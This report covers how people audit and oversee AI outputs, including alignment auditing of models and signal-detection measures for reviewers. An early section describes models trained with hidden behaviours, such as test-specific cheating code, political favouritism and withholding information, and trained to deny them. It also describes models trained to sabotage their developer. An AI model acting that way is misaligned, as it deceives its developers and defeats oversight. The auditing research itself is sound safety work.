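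No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. Guessing would give 12.5 per cent, so if people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the trigger, a score of 50 per cent would mean they recognised it about 43 per cent of the time. None of the methods worked for the visual styles. People who saw all the pictures did best overall, but not significantly better than those who saw pictures from the best single method.

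Pictures of what activated the network's inner neurons were less helpful than pictures of what activated the output for the wrong label. Casper and colleagues suggest that many of the inner neurons had little to do with the trigger and produced distracting pictures. This is a reason not to show auditors more internals just because they are available.

A real audit would be harder, since no one would give the auditor a list that included the right answer. Planted triggers tend to have a strong effect on the model, which may make them easier to find than faults that arise naturally. The team also tested 16 feature attribution methods on images that contained a patch. Most did little or no better than a simple edge detector at marking the patch.

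### AI agents as first investigators

Casper and colleagues found that people did better on these questions than CLIP, an AI model that matches pictures with text. But AI agents can now carry out a whole investigation, as many times as researchers like. Sheshadri and colleagues used such agents to compare auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

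The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Planted behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
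| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words are fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Replies after a change to the internals meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In each of the three best tools, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts and the agent received all the replies together. None of the three used the audited model's internals. The same techniques gave no improvement when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

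Tools that used the internals helped mainly with models that were easier to audit. The team had trained these models on documents describing the planted behaviour and had used the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The tools raised average success on these models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession.

Features made a large difference in some cases. One group of models argued against AI regulation when discussing particular laws. On a model from the easier group, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts without features and 8 of 16 with them. The improvement came from features related to government and regulation, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But two of the prompting tools each led to 15 successes.

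The agent also missed evidence from its tools. One planted behaviour was to cheat at programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The agent saw a feature related to programming competitions but asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for cheating. Raw features would have been even harder to use, since the team had to filter them in several stages before giving them to the agent.

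The transcripts also distracted the agent. Agents that read summaries of the transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents without the summaries, and half of those that read them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. One planted behaviour, animal welfare, led some models to withhold information from users who might harm animals. Agents with only ordinary conversation found this behaviour in 60 of 64 attempts, while agents with the transcripts found it in 37 of 64. An agent's report could narrow a human auditor's search, just as a list of known faults could.

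These success rates make the agent look more useful than it would be to a person, who would have to check ten guesses to find one that is right. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a sound model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included sound models in a smaller test. A person working with an agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, and a method that catches only half of such models would still catch all three one time in eight.

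Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported an earlier test in which an agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Taylor and colleagues still concluded in December 2025 that people were better than agents at detection. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use their tools better.

For now, an agent may be most useful for collecting evidence. An interface could show the auditor the conversations the agent found and ask for the auditor's own explanation before revealing the agent's guesses. The DeepMind fact-checking results support this order, because people who saw evidence without a verdict made fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong. But fact-checking is much simpler than auditing, so a designer should test this order before relying on it.

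### Choosing a display without a direct comparison

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same internals of a language model in different ways and compared how many faults they found. Casper and colleagues compared methods that produced different pictures, and *AuditBench* measured an AI agent's success rather than a person's. Lindsey and colleagues say their interactive interface was essential because the raw graphs were not very useful, but they did not compare the interface with another display.

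For now, a designer could start with a short list of the features that differ most between an anomalous case and a similar normal one. This kind of comparison revealed both the inactive "can't answer" features and the feature for reward models' mistakes, though the people using it were experts on the method. Each entry should link to example texts so that the auditor can check the label. The designer can show the full graph later, once the auditor has a specific hypothesis to test. For the pump invoice, the developer could compare the model's activity on the digital file and on a paper scan of the same page. If "digital document" is near the top of the list, the developer could suppress that feature to test whether it caused the approval.

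## Ordering the review and keeping analysts alert when faults are rare

A developer tracing one suspicious approval can decide when to open each display, but a clerk working through a queue usually sees the system's verdict and explanation as soon as an invoice opens. Showing them later might make the clerk think first, as Kaur and colleagues proposed. But a clerk who has just approved 99 sound invoices may not think very hard about the hundredth, even if the verdict and explanation appear later.

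### Making people think before they see the advice

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes a person reason about the case. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 online workers.

For each photograph of a meal, the workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and listed four replacements, with the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each. On a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested removing a different ingredient.

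In two of the designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared at once, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the three forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. Each person tried two designs, and some worked without AI. These are the results for choosing the ingredient to remove:

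| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse on the meals where the AI was right. The averages imply that on those meals, about 72 per cent chose correctly with immediate advice and about 67 per cent with a forcing step. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing steps would lower average accuracy for a model that is rarely wrong, while still helping people catch more of its mistakes.

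The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing first is better than waiting or clicking. But choosing first has a practical advantage for a clerk, because it leaves a record. If the clerk first answers "hold" but finally answers "approve", the system can send the case to a colleague for review. In the apartment experiments, visible coefficients did no significant harm when people had priced the apartments before seeing the model, though other parts of the procedure had also changed.

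Users rated the forcing designs only slightly worse than immediate advice. On a five-point scale, they rated them as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI a little less (3.72 against 3.91) and were less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these two differences was significant. Buçinca and colleagues still describe a trade-off, because people who gave higher ratings for trust and preference tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. This may be partly because people who trust an AI follow its bad advice.

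Forcing steps may also help some analysts more than others. When the AI was wrong, people got better at choosing which ingredient to remove, whether or not they enjoy demanding thinking. But only those who do got significantly better at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement.

The time adds up as well. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 invoices would take more than eight hours.

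### Prompts to question a plan

Another kind of forcing step is a question about the output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such questions on 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. The five tasks included analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, so it repeated any error in it.

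The assumptions prompt asked people to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed, either by picking from a list or in their own words. The what-if prompt asked them to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. One group answered both prompts and another answered neither. Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers scored whether the feedback correctly identified the planted error or the absence of one.

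The assumptions group was the most accurate in the paper's raw scores, but the least accurate in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks.

| Prompt | Rank in the raw scores | Adjusted accuracy in the paper | Adjusted accuracy if the coding was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| None | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4th | 58% | 42% |

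Adjustment can change a ranking, but here it reversed the whole ranking and the task results too. In the raw scores, people did worse on tasks with a planted error, while in the model they did better on them, even though everyone did all five tasks. The simplest explanation is that correct answers and mistakes were swapped in the model. The paper's discussion supports this, because it treats the low figure for the assumptions group as a sign of fewer mistakes. The last column shows what the figures would be in that case.

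Even the raw scores only weakly support Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the assumptions prompt works best. The assumptions group was significantly more accurate than the what-if group, but not significantly more accurate than the group with no prompt. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that the prompt either helps or does harm.

### Why a prompt to reflect may fail

A prompt can only help people use information they have or can find. A clerk could think carefully about the assumptions behind the pump invoice's approval, decide they were reasonable, and still not know about the earlier payment.

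Prompts can also direct attention to the wrong place. Both of Ghosh and colleagues' prompts asked about steps that were in the plan, so they were poorly suited to finding a missing step. The what-if prompt also required people to imagine a change and follow its effects through the rest of the plan. The researchers suggest that this is too demanding for a quick review, and that two prompts in a row may spread people's attention too thinly. People nevertheless rated the pair as more helpful than either prompt alone.

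A prompt that makes people suspicious may not lead them to check. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. They describe an experiment in which measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

A better question would be one the clerk can't answer without checking. The clerk could guess at an answer to "What might be wrong with this approval?" but would have to look in the ledger to answer "What is the date of the last payment for this delivery?" One person in Ghosh and colleagues' interviews used the assumptions prompt in much the same way, going back to a step in the plan and noticing that it relied on information missing from the source document.

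### Why people miss rare faults

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong often enough for people to expect mistakes. In real work, only one case in a hundred, or fewer, may have a fault, and people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the pictures did.

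The rarity of each kind of fault matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A clerk who often catches invoices with the wrong tax code may still miss a rarer fault, such as a duplicate invoice.

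People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not change reliably (0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37). Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the 1.80 figure. The shift was no smaller among professionals than among novices.

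People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* argues that many misses are hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance. Letting a clerk take back an approval for a minute or two might therefore help. However, in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones even when they could correct their responses. Dividing the search into smaller parts doesn't seem to help either. In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) split the items into two groups and showed them in different places or at different times, but neither method counteracted the effect.

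A clearer heat map may therefore help people tell faulty cases from sound ones, but it won't make them more willing to report a fault or keep them looking for longer. Which of the two causes matters more may also depend on the job. A clerk who reads "already paid: yes" doesn't have to weigh faint evidence, so stopping too soon is probably the bigger danger. Someone judging whether a price looks inflated has to decide how much evidence is enough.

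In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, people became even less willing to report rare targets when they learned after every case whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Laboratory studies that give such feedback may therefore overstate the effect for jobs where people seldom learn the outcome. Without feedback, people who classify things one at a time can even shift the other way and start counting milder cases as the rare kind. An analyst looking for inflated prices might then raise more false alarms as real cases became scarcer.

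### Fatigue over a shift

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

It isn't clear how far this applies to a queue of invoices. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments look for signals that soon disappear, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. Clerks can likewise reread an invoice, although they may not bother to when they are tired.

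In long sessions, analysts may also miss faults because they are tired or because faults are rare, and these causes are easy to confuse. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes a simulation in which people watched several surveillance cameras for two hours. They missed about 45 per cent of the threats when there were only two, and 25 per cent when there were 25. The sessions were the same length, so the difference is probably due to rarity.

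Rotating clerks between tasks would shorten each clerk's time on the queue, but faults would be just as rare for the next clerk. Before rotating them, a company could check whether its clerks catch fewer planted faults in the last hour of a shift than in the first. If they don't, rotation would mostly add handovers.

### Planted cases and practice blocks

Airports can insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell screeners immediately whether they spotted the weapon. Screeners then see threats more often and get feedback on cases where the answer is known. An accounts department could likewise add fake duplicate invoices to the review queue, with a safeguard to stop anyone from paying them.

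The laboratory evidence is better for short blocks of practice in which targets are common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe's team to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only one increased the detection of rare targets. It alternated long periods of rare targets, without feedback, with short bursts of common targets, with feedback. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that professionals miss rare targets too.

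The practice bursts seem to work because people get feedback only when targets are common, so they overestimate how common targets are in the rest of the work. Feedback has to stay in the practice block, because telling analysts "correct, nothing wrong" after every ordinary invoice could undo the benefit.

The bursts also led to more false alarms, as one would expect if they make people more willing to report a target but no better at recognising one. Suppose that clerks reviewing 1,000 invoices, 10 of them faulty, catch 7 of the faults and wrongly hold 2 per cent of the sound invoices. After a practice block, they catch 8 and wrongly hold 4 per cent. Using the earlier figures, the extra fault caught saves €400. Clearing the 20 or so extra sound invoices costs about €100, at €5 for each ledger search. Catching the extra fault is worth the additional false alarms unless the delays annoy suppliers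 enough to cost the company more than €300.

Mixing planted cases into ordinary work has had less consistent results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding them did not lead to more detections than having two people screen each case. A second reader is expensive but could catch many faults that the first misses. If two readers each missed 30 per cent of faults independently, 9 per cent would get past both. In practice the figure would be higher, because both would tend to miss the same difficult cases.

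Planting enough cases to make faults seem common is also a lot of work. The company would have to add 100 faulty invoices to the 1,000 in the queue to raise the share of faulty ones from 1 to 10 per cent, and 980 to raise it to 50 per cent.

In experiments where people searched for letters, planting targets helped them find mainly the letter that was planted. A department that plants only repeat bills shouldn't expect clerks to get better at noticing changed bank details. Clerks may also start to dismiss real oddities as tests, so the system should promptly show them which cases it planted.

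Some researchers have given people false feedback, telling them they had missed targets that were never there. This can reduce the low-prevalence effect. But in a mammogram task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated reports of missed targets made people report targets too readily. Analysts who discovered the deception would have good reason to distrust later feedback.

Changing the question analysts answer may be simpler. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people had to pick the item most similar to a target on every trial, whether or not a target was present. This greatly reduced the tendency to miss rare targets in three experiments with about 40 adults each. A clerk could similarly pick the most doubtful invoice in each batch of 20 and check it in the ledger. Because every batch would require a choice, the clerk couldn't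 answer "nothing here" out of habit. The clerk would still need a way to flag a second invoice in the same batch.

### Ranking cases by suspicion

Ranking raises the share of faulty cases without inventing any. Software gives each output a suspicion score, and the analyst starts with the highest.

If the 200 highest-scoring of the same 1,000 outputs include 8 of the 10 faulty ones, 4 per cent of the top 200 are faulty, compared with 0.25 per cent of the rest. Suppose clerks catch 70 per cent of faults when 1 per cent of cases are faulty, as in the tool searches, but 75 per cent in the top 200 and only 50 per cent in the rest. The 75 and 50 per cent rates are guesses.

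| Procedure | Cases read | Faulty cases among them | Faults found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything in order of arrival | 1,000 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Read 200 at random | 200 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Read the 200 most suspicious | 200 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Read the 200 most suspicious, then the rest | 1,000 | 10 | 7.0 |

In this example, ranking saves a lot of reading for clerks who stop after the top 200 cases. They read about 33 cases for each fault they find, compared with 143 when they read everything. But clerks who read all 1,000 find the same number of faults with or without ranking, because with ranking they catch one more near the top and miss one more further down.

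The guess that clerks would catch only slightly more in the top 200 is consistent with Caruso and colleagues' analysis. They found that each percentage point of difference in prevalence was associated with a shift of about 0.05 standard deviations in people's willingness to report a target. Going from 1 to 4 per cent would shift willingness by about 0.16 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the average effect. A ranking would have to concentrate the faults much more than this to make clerks noticeably more alert.

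The benefit also depends on how well the score ranks the faults. Ranking by the invoice model's own confidence would probably put the pump invoice near the bottom. A ranking no better than chance would put only 2 of the 10 faults in the top 200. The score should therefore come from something that doesn't share the model's fault, such as a rule that compares each amount and delivery date with past payments.

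Clerks should still read a random sample of the low-scoring cases, but they can learn little about faults this rare from one sample. If 2 of the remaining 800 outputs are faulty, a random sample of 100 has only a 23 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The company would have to combine many weeks of results to learn what its ranking misses.

It may be better not to show clerks the score. In search experiments, telling people that a target is unlikely on a particular trial makes them less willing to report one and quicker to give up. A clerk who sees that an invoice ranks 950th out of 1,000 learns much the same thing. The system could use the scores to choose the cases, then add the random sample and shuffle them all.

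A shorter queue also makes forcing steps more practical. Thirty seconds of independent judgement before each verdict would take 100 minutes for 200 invoices, instead of more than eight hours for all 1,000.

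## Measuring detection and diagnosis

Forcing steps, practice blocks and warnings can all change how readily people flag a case. Overall accuracy mixes this readiness with people's ability to tell faulty cases from sound ones, and a measure of detection has to separate the two.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose the manufacturer tests two presentations on the same 200 outputs of the invoice model, 20 of them faulty. With presentation A, clerks flag 12 of the faulty outputs and 18 of the sound ones. With presentation B, they flag 16 faulty outputs and 54 sound ones.

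| | Accept everything | Presentation A | Presentation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Misses | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| False alarms | 0 | 18 | 54 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% | 71% |
| Hit rate (hits / 20 faulty outputs) | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate (false alarms / 180 sound outputs) | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Share of flags that are right | – | 40% | 23% |

Because most outputs are sound, accuracy mainly rewards analysts for not flagging anything. An analyst who accepts every output without looking can have high accuracy but finds no faults. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) makes the same point about language models that check medical text, where a model biased towards one answer can have high accuracy if the other answer is rarely right.

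A company can use the share of flags that are right to estimate how much time clerks will waste on sound invoices, but this share depends on how common faults are. If only 1 per cent of outputs were faulty and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 6 per cent of A's flags and 3 per cent of B's would be right. A company should therefore recalculate the share for the fault rate it expects in real work, and remember that people also flag less readily when faults are rare.

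### Sensitivity and the response criterion

*Signal detection theory* assumes that each output gives the analyst some amount of evidence of a fault, and that the analyst flags the output if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Faulty outputs give more evidence on average, but the two kinds overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The *response criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

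d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.842. For presentation A, d′ is 0.253 − (−1.282), or about 1.53, and c is 0.51. For presentation B, d′ is 0.842 − (−0.524), or about 1.37, and c is −0.16. A positive c means people are reluctant to flag.

In theory, clerks who saw one faulty and one sound output side by side would pick out the faulty one 86 per cent of the time with A and 83 per cent with B. With only 20 faulty outputs, this difference could easily be due to chance. B's clerks find more faults because they flag more outputs (70 instead of 30), not because they discriminate better. If A's clerks raised as many false alarms as B's, they would in theory catch about 17 of the 20 faults.

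The same calculation changes the interpretation of a result from Palod and colleagues, who found that people judged 60.4 per cent of a model's answers correctly whether they saw a full reasoning trace or arguments for and against the answer. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit, d′ is about 0.57 with the trace and 0.54 with the arguments, compared with 0.16 for the answer alone. The two groups therefore told right answers from wrong ones about equally well, although Palod and colleagues concluded that only the arguments improved this ability. People who saw the arguments were just more willing to reject answers.

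These formulas assume that the evidence varies as much among faulty cases as among sound ones. If it doesn't, d′ can change when analysts change only their threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that the assumption failed for all three language models tested, and cites similar results for human memory. A safer method is to ask analysts to rate how suspicious each output is on a five-point scale, then calculate the hit and false-alarm rates at each possible cut-off. One presentation is clearly better than another if it gives a higher hit rate at every false-alarm rate.

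The formulas also fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faulty cases, and does the same for false alarms and sound cases. This can mislead when faults are rare. A clerk who flagged none of the 200 outputs would still get a d′ of 0.79, from corrected hit and false-alarm rates of 0.5/21 and 0.5/181. It is better to report such clerks separately.

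### The cost of a miss

Sensitivity alone can't determine which presentation to use, because misses and false alarms have different costs. B prevents four misses but adds 36 false alarms, so it is worth using as it stands if a miss costs more than nine times as much as a false alarm. If a missed fault costs €400, as before, B is worth using when a false alarm costs €20 in clerks' time and delayed payments, but not when it costs €60.

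| Procedure | Accuracy | Total cost if a false alarm costs €20 | Total cost if a false alarm costs €60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 90% | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| Presentation A | 87% | €3,560 | €4,280 |
| Presentation B | 71% | €2,680 | €4,840 |
| Flag everything | 10% | €3,600 | €10,800 |

The company can also change how readily clerks flag. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best threshold depends on prevalence, sensitivity and the costs and benefits of each outcome. If correct decisions cost nothing, it is

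best c = ln[(1 − p)/p × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss] / d′

where p is the prevalence and ln is the natural logarithm. With a prevalence of 10 per cent and a false alarm costing €20, the best criterion for A's clerks is ln(9 × 0.05) / 1.53, or −0.52. Their actual criterion, 0.51, is much too cautious. At −0.52 they would catch about 18 of the 20 faults and raise about 72 false alarms, at a total cost of about €2,240. The best choice may therefore be presentation A with instructions to flag more readily, though the company would have to test whether clerks follow them.

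### The balanced verifiability score

Hit and false-alarm rates don't show how much people could have done without the explanation. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score that accounts for this. A rater, either a person or a language model, first judges without seeing the model's justification whether an answer is correct. The same rater or another then judges it with the justification. The team sorts the answers into four groups and calculates the share of each group that the rater judges correctly with the justification.

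| Answer | Judgement without the justification | What a good justification does | Cell score if the rater accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted (a miss) | Exposes the error | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejected (a hit) | Leaves the error visible | 0 |
| Right | Rejected (a false alarm) | Shows that the answer is right | 1 |
| Right | Accepted | Gives no reason for doubt | 1 |

The *balanced verifiability score* is the average of the four cells:

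v_bal = ¼ × (v_miss + v_hit + v_false alarm + v_accepted)

A rater who accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses scores 0.5, however accurate the model is, so a designer should look at the four cells as well as the average. The score also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, so it can't replace a calculation of the harm each causes.

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 university students on 40 answers to competition maths problems, half of them wrong. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight with them. Accuracy was 83.6 per cent without justifications and 80.9 per cent with them, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. The paper reports no significance test for this difference. The team had selected students who were good at this kind of task. The result suggests that the justifications gave capable readers little help, but it is weak evidence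 that the justifications lowered accuracy.

The paper's other findings come from three language models acting as raters. More accurate models often scored lower. On school maths, the small model Tulu 3.1 8B was right 88.2 per cent of the time and scored 0.788, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 was right 95.9 per cent of the time and scored 0.569. The difference in scores came mostly from wrong answers. The pattern was similar at an earlier stage of Tulu's training, when its developers trained it to produce answers that people preferred. Its accuracy rose from 65.9 to 82.2 per cent, but of the errors that the raters missed without the justification, the share they caught with it fell from 71.7 to 60.2 per cent. The team suggests that this kind of training makes the reasoning behind wrong answers more convincing.

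The pattern may have other explanations. A more accurate model gets only the harder questions wrong, and errors on hard questions may be harder to spot regardless of how the model writes. It also makes few errors to study. DeepSeek-V3 answered 95.9 per cent of 200 questions correctly, so half of its score depends on about eight wrong answers. The pattern also had exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which answered 90.3 per cent of the competition problems correctly and had the highest score on them, 0.833.

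Rewording the justifications did not reliably raise the scores. Numbered steps, a more professional style and simpler language each lowered the scores on school maths, by up to 0.080, and had mixed effects on other questions. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain usually raised the score by less than 0.02, and hedging every answer often worked equally well.

Adding outside information did help. For maths, another step compared each answer with alternative answers to the same question and wrote any disagreements into the justification. This raised maths scores by 0.024 to 0.083 but did not reliably help with factual questions. For those, a stronger model checked each claim, and the model that rewrote the justification then added a note beside any claim the stronger model had judged wrong or uncheckable. These notes raised scores by 0.026 to 0.086. However, they also gave the raters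 the stronger model's verdicts, and nobody tested the notes on people. In the DeepMind experiment, showing people a verdict helped them when the verdict was right and misled them when it was wrong.

### Language models as stand-in judges

Zhu and colleagues used language models because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. To check whether this was reasonable, they compared the models' judgements with the students', using *Cohen's kappa*:

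kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between a model and a student, measured by kappa, was 0.50 when both saw the justifications. When both saw only the answers, kappa was 0.48 if the model could reason first and 0.07 if it could not. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, a kappa of 0.50 means that they agreed on about three judgements in four.

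Two raters who are usually right will usually agree, even if their mistakes are unrelated. With justifications, the students were right 80.9 per cent of the time and the models 84.8 per cent. With unrelated mistakes, they would have agreed about 71.5 per cent of the time, giving a kappa of about 0.43. Without justifications, the same calculation gives 0.47, almost exactly the observed value. The study therefore provides little evidence that the models miss the same errors as people, which is what a designer needs to know. Calculating agreement on the wrong answers alone would be a better check.

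A poorly matched judge can reverse the conclusion. Without justifications or time to reason, the models were right only 55.0 per cent of the time, so justifications appeared to improve their accuracy by almost 30 points. The students, who were much better than the models at judging answers without justifications, did not improve when given them. The comparison covered only maths, so no humans checked the results on factual questions.

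Language models could still help a designer discard weak versions of a display before recruiting participants, but the final comparison should use people like the intended analysts.

### Scoring a diagnosis

An analyst who flags the pump invoice may not know what went wrong, so diagnosis needs its own scores. At least four are useful.

**Locating the faulty step.** As in the maths study of four layouts, the analyst names the place where the error first appears, which may be a step in a reasoning trace or a field on an invoice. The scoring key should name the first wrong step, since an early mistake makes later results wrong too. For a missing step, it should accept either of the neighbouring positions. Guessing also earns some credit, so the score needs a correction:

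corrected score = (share located − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

Here n is the number of steps. If analysts locate 60 per cent of the errors in five-step traces, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 50 per cent. It helps to report this score both for all faulty cases and for only those analysts flagged, because a presentation that leads analysts to flag more cases will raise the first figure more easily than the second.

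To test diagnosis, the analyst writes down one explanation of the fault. Two graders who don't know which presentation the analyst saw then compare it with a key written in advance. For a model that approves invoices, "something about the document" might earn one point, "it approves clean digital files" two, and "it learned this because clerks mostly put paper scans on hold" three. Allowing several guesses inflates the score, as in *AuditBench*, where agents could make ten. Some of the models should have no fault, so that the test also measures how often analysts invent a cause.

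One test of diagnosis is to show the analyst new inputs and ask whether the model will get each one wrong. Well-chosen inputs can separate people who understand the fault from those who know only one of its effects. For example, if the invoice model approves digital files and holds scans, and every invoice is otherwise in order, it will get only the scans wrong.

| New invoice | Model's output | Correct? | Prediction of someone who thinks it misses repeat bills | Prediction of someone who knows it relies on file type |
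|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, already paid | Approve | No | Wrong | Wrong |
| Scan, already paid | Hold | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Digital, not yet paid | Approve | Yes | Right | Right |
| Scan, not yet paid | Hold | No | Right | Wrong |

With equal numbers of each kind, the first person predicts half of the failures and raises false alarms on half of the sound outputs, so d′ is zero. The second person makes no mistakes. If the test had contained only digital files, both would have scored perfectly.

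**Repairing the model.** The developer proposes a change, the team applies it, and the spurious score shows how much of the fault remains:

share of the fault removed = 1 − (score after the repair / score before)

If changing scans to digital files turned 90 per cent of holds into approvals before the repair and 18 per cent afterwards, the repair removed 80 per cent of the fault. The team should also check that the model hasn't become worse on other invoices. The repair score is the most realistic but the slowest to collect, and it doesn't measure diagnosis alone, because retraining on a wider range of invoices might remove the fault without anyone knowing what it was. The team should therefore compare it with the score of developers who tried to repair the same model without the explanation.

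### Simulatability, trust and satisfaction

Researchers often use measures that are easier to collect. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these measures predict how well people deal with an AI's mistakes. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage, and was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its answer by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

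In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers, a test of simulatability. In a separate experiment, 65 people saw the AI's recommendations and explanations and then judged the fat content themselves.

| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Own judgement correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own judgement correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
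| Trust when predicting the AI's answer, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when making their own judgement, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

The prediction task showed no difference between the explanations, but people were much better at resisting the AI's mistakes when it showed similar meals than when it listed ingredients. Yet in the second experiment, 65 per cent trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63 per cent preferred that explanation. A designer who relied on the prediction task or these ratings would have had no reason to choose the safer explanation. The team repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

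Part of the reason may be that people have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer, but not to make their own judgement. The people making predictions also knew each meal's true fat content, so they never had to work out whether the AI was wrong. In the apartment experiments, too, the people who best predicted the model's prices were among those who did least to correct its worst price.

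Trust is somewhat related to detection. In Park and colleagues' study, where participants read moral reasoning, those who trusted the model more were less likely to report an error (r = −0.45). This is partly desirable, since noticing an error is a good reason to trust a model less. But a correlation of that size leaves about 80 per cent of the variation in error reports unexplained. Trust was much more closely related to agreement with the model's verdict (r = 0.82), and confident wording reduced error reports without changing trust.

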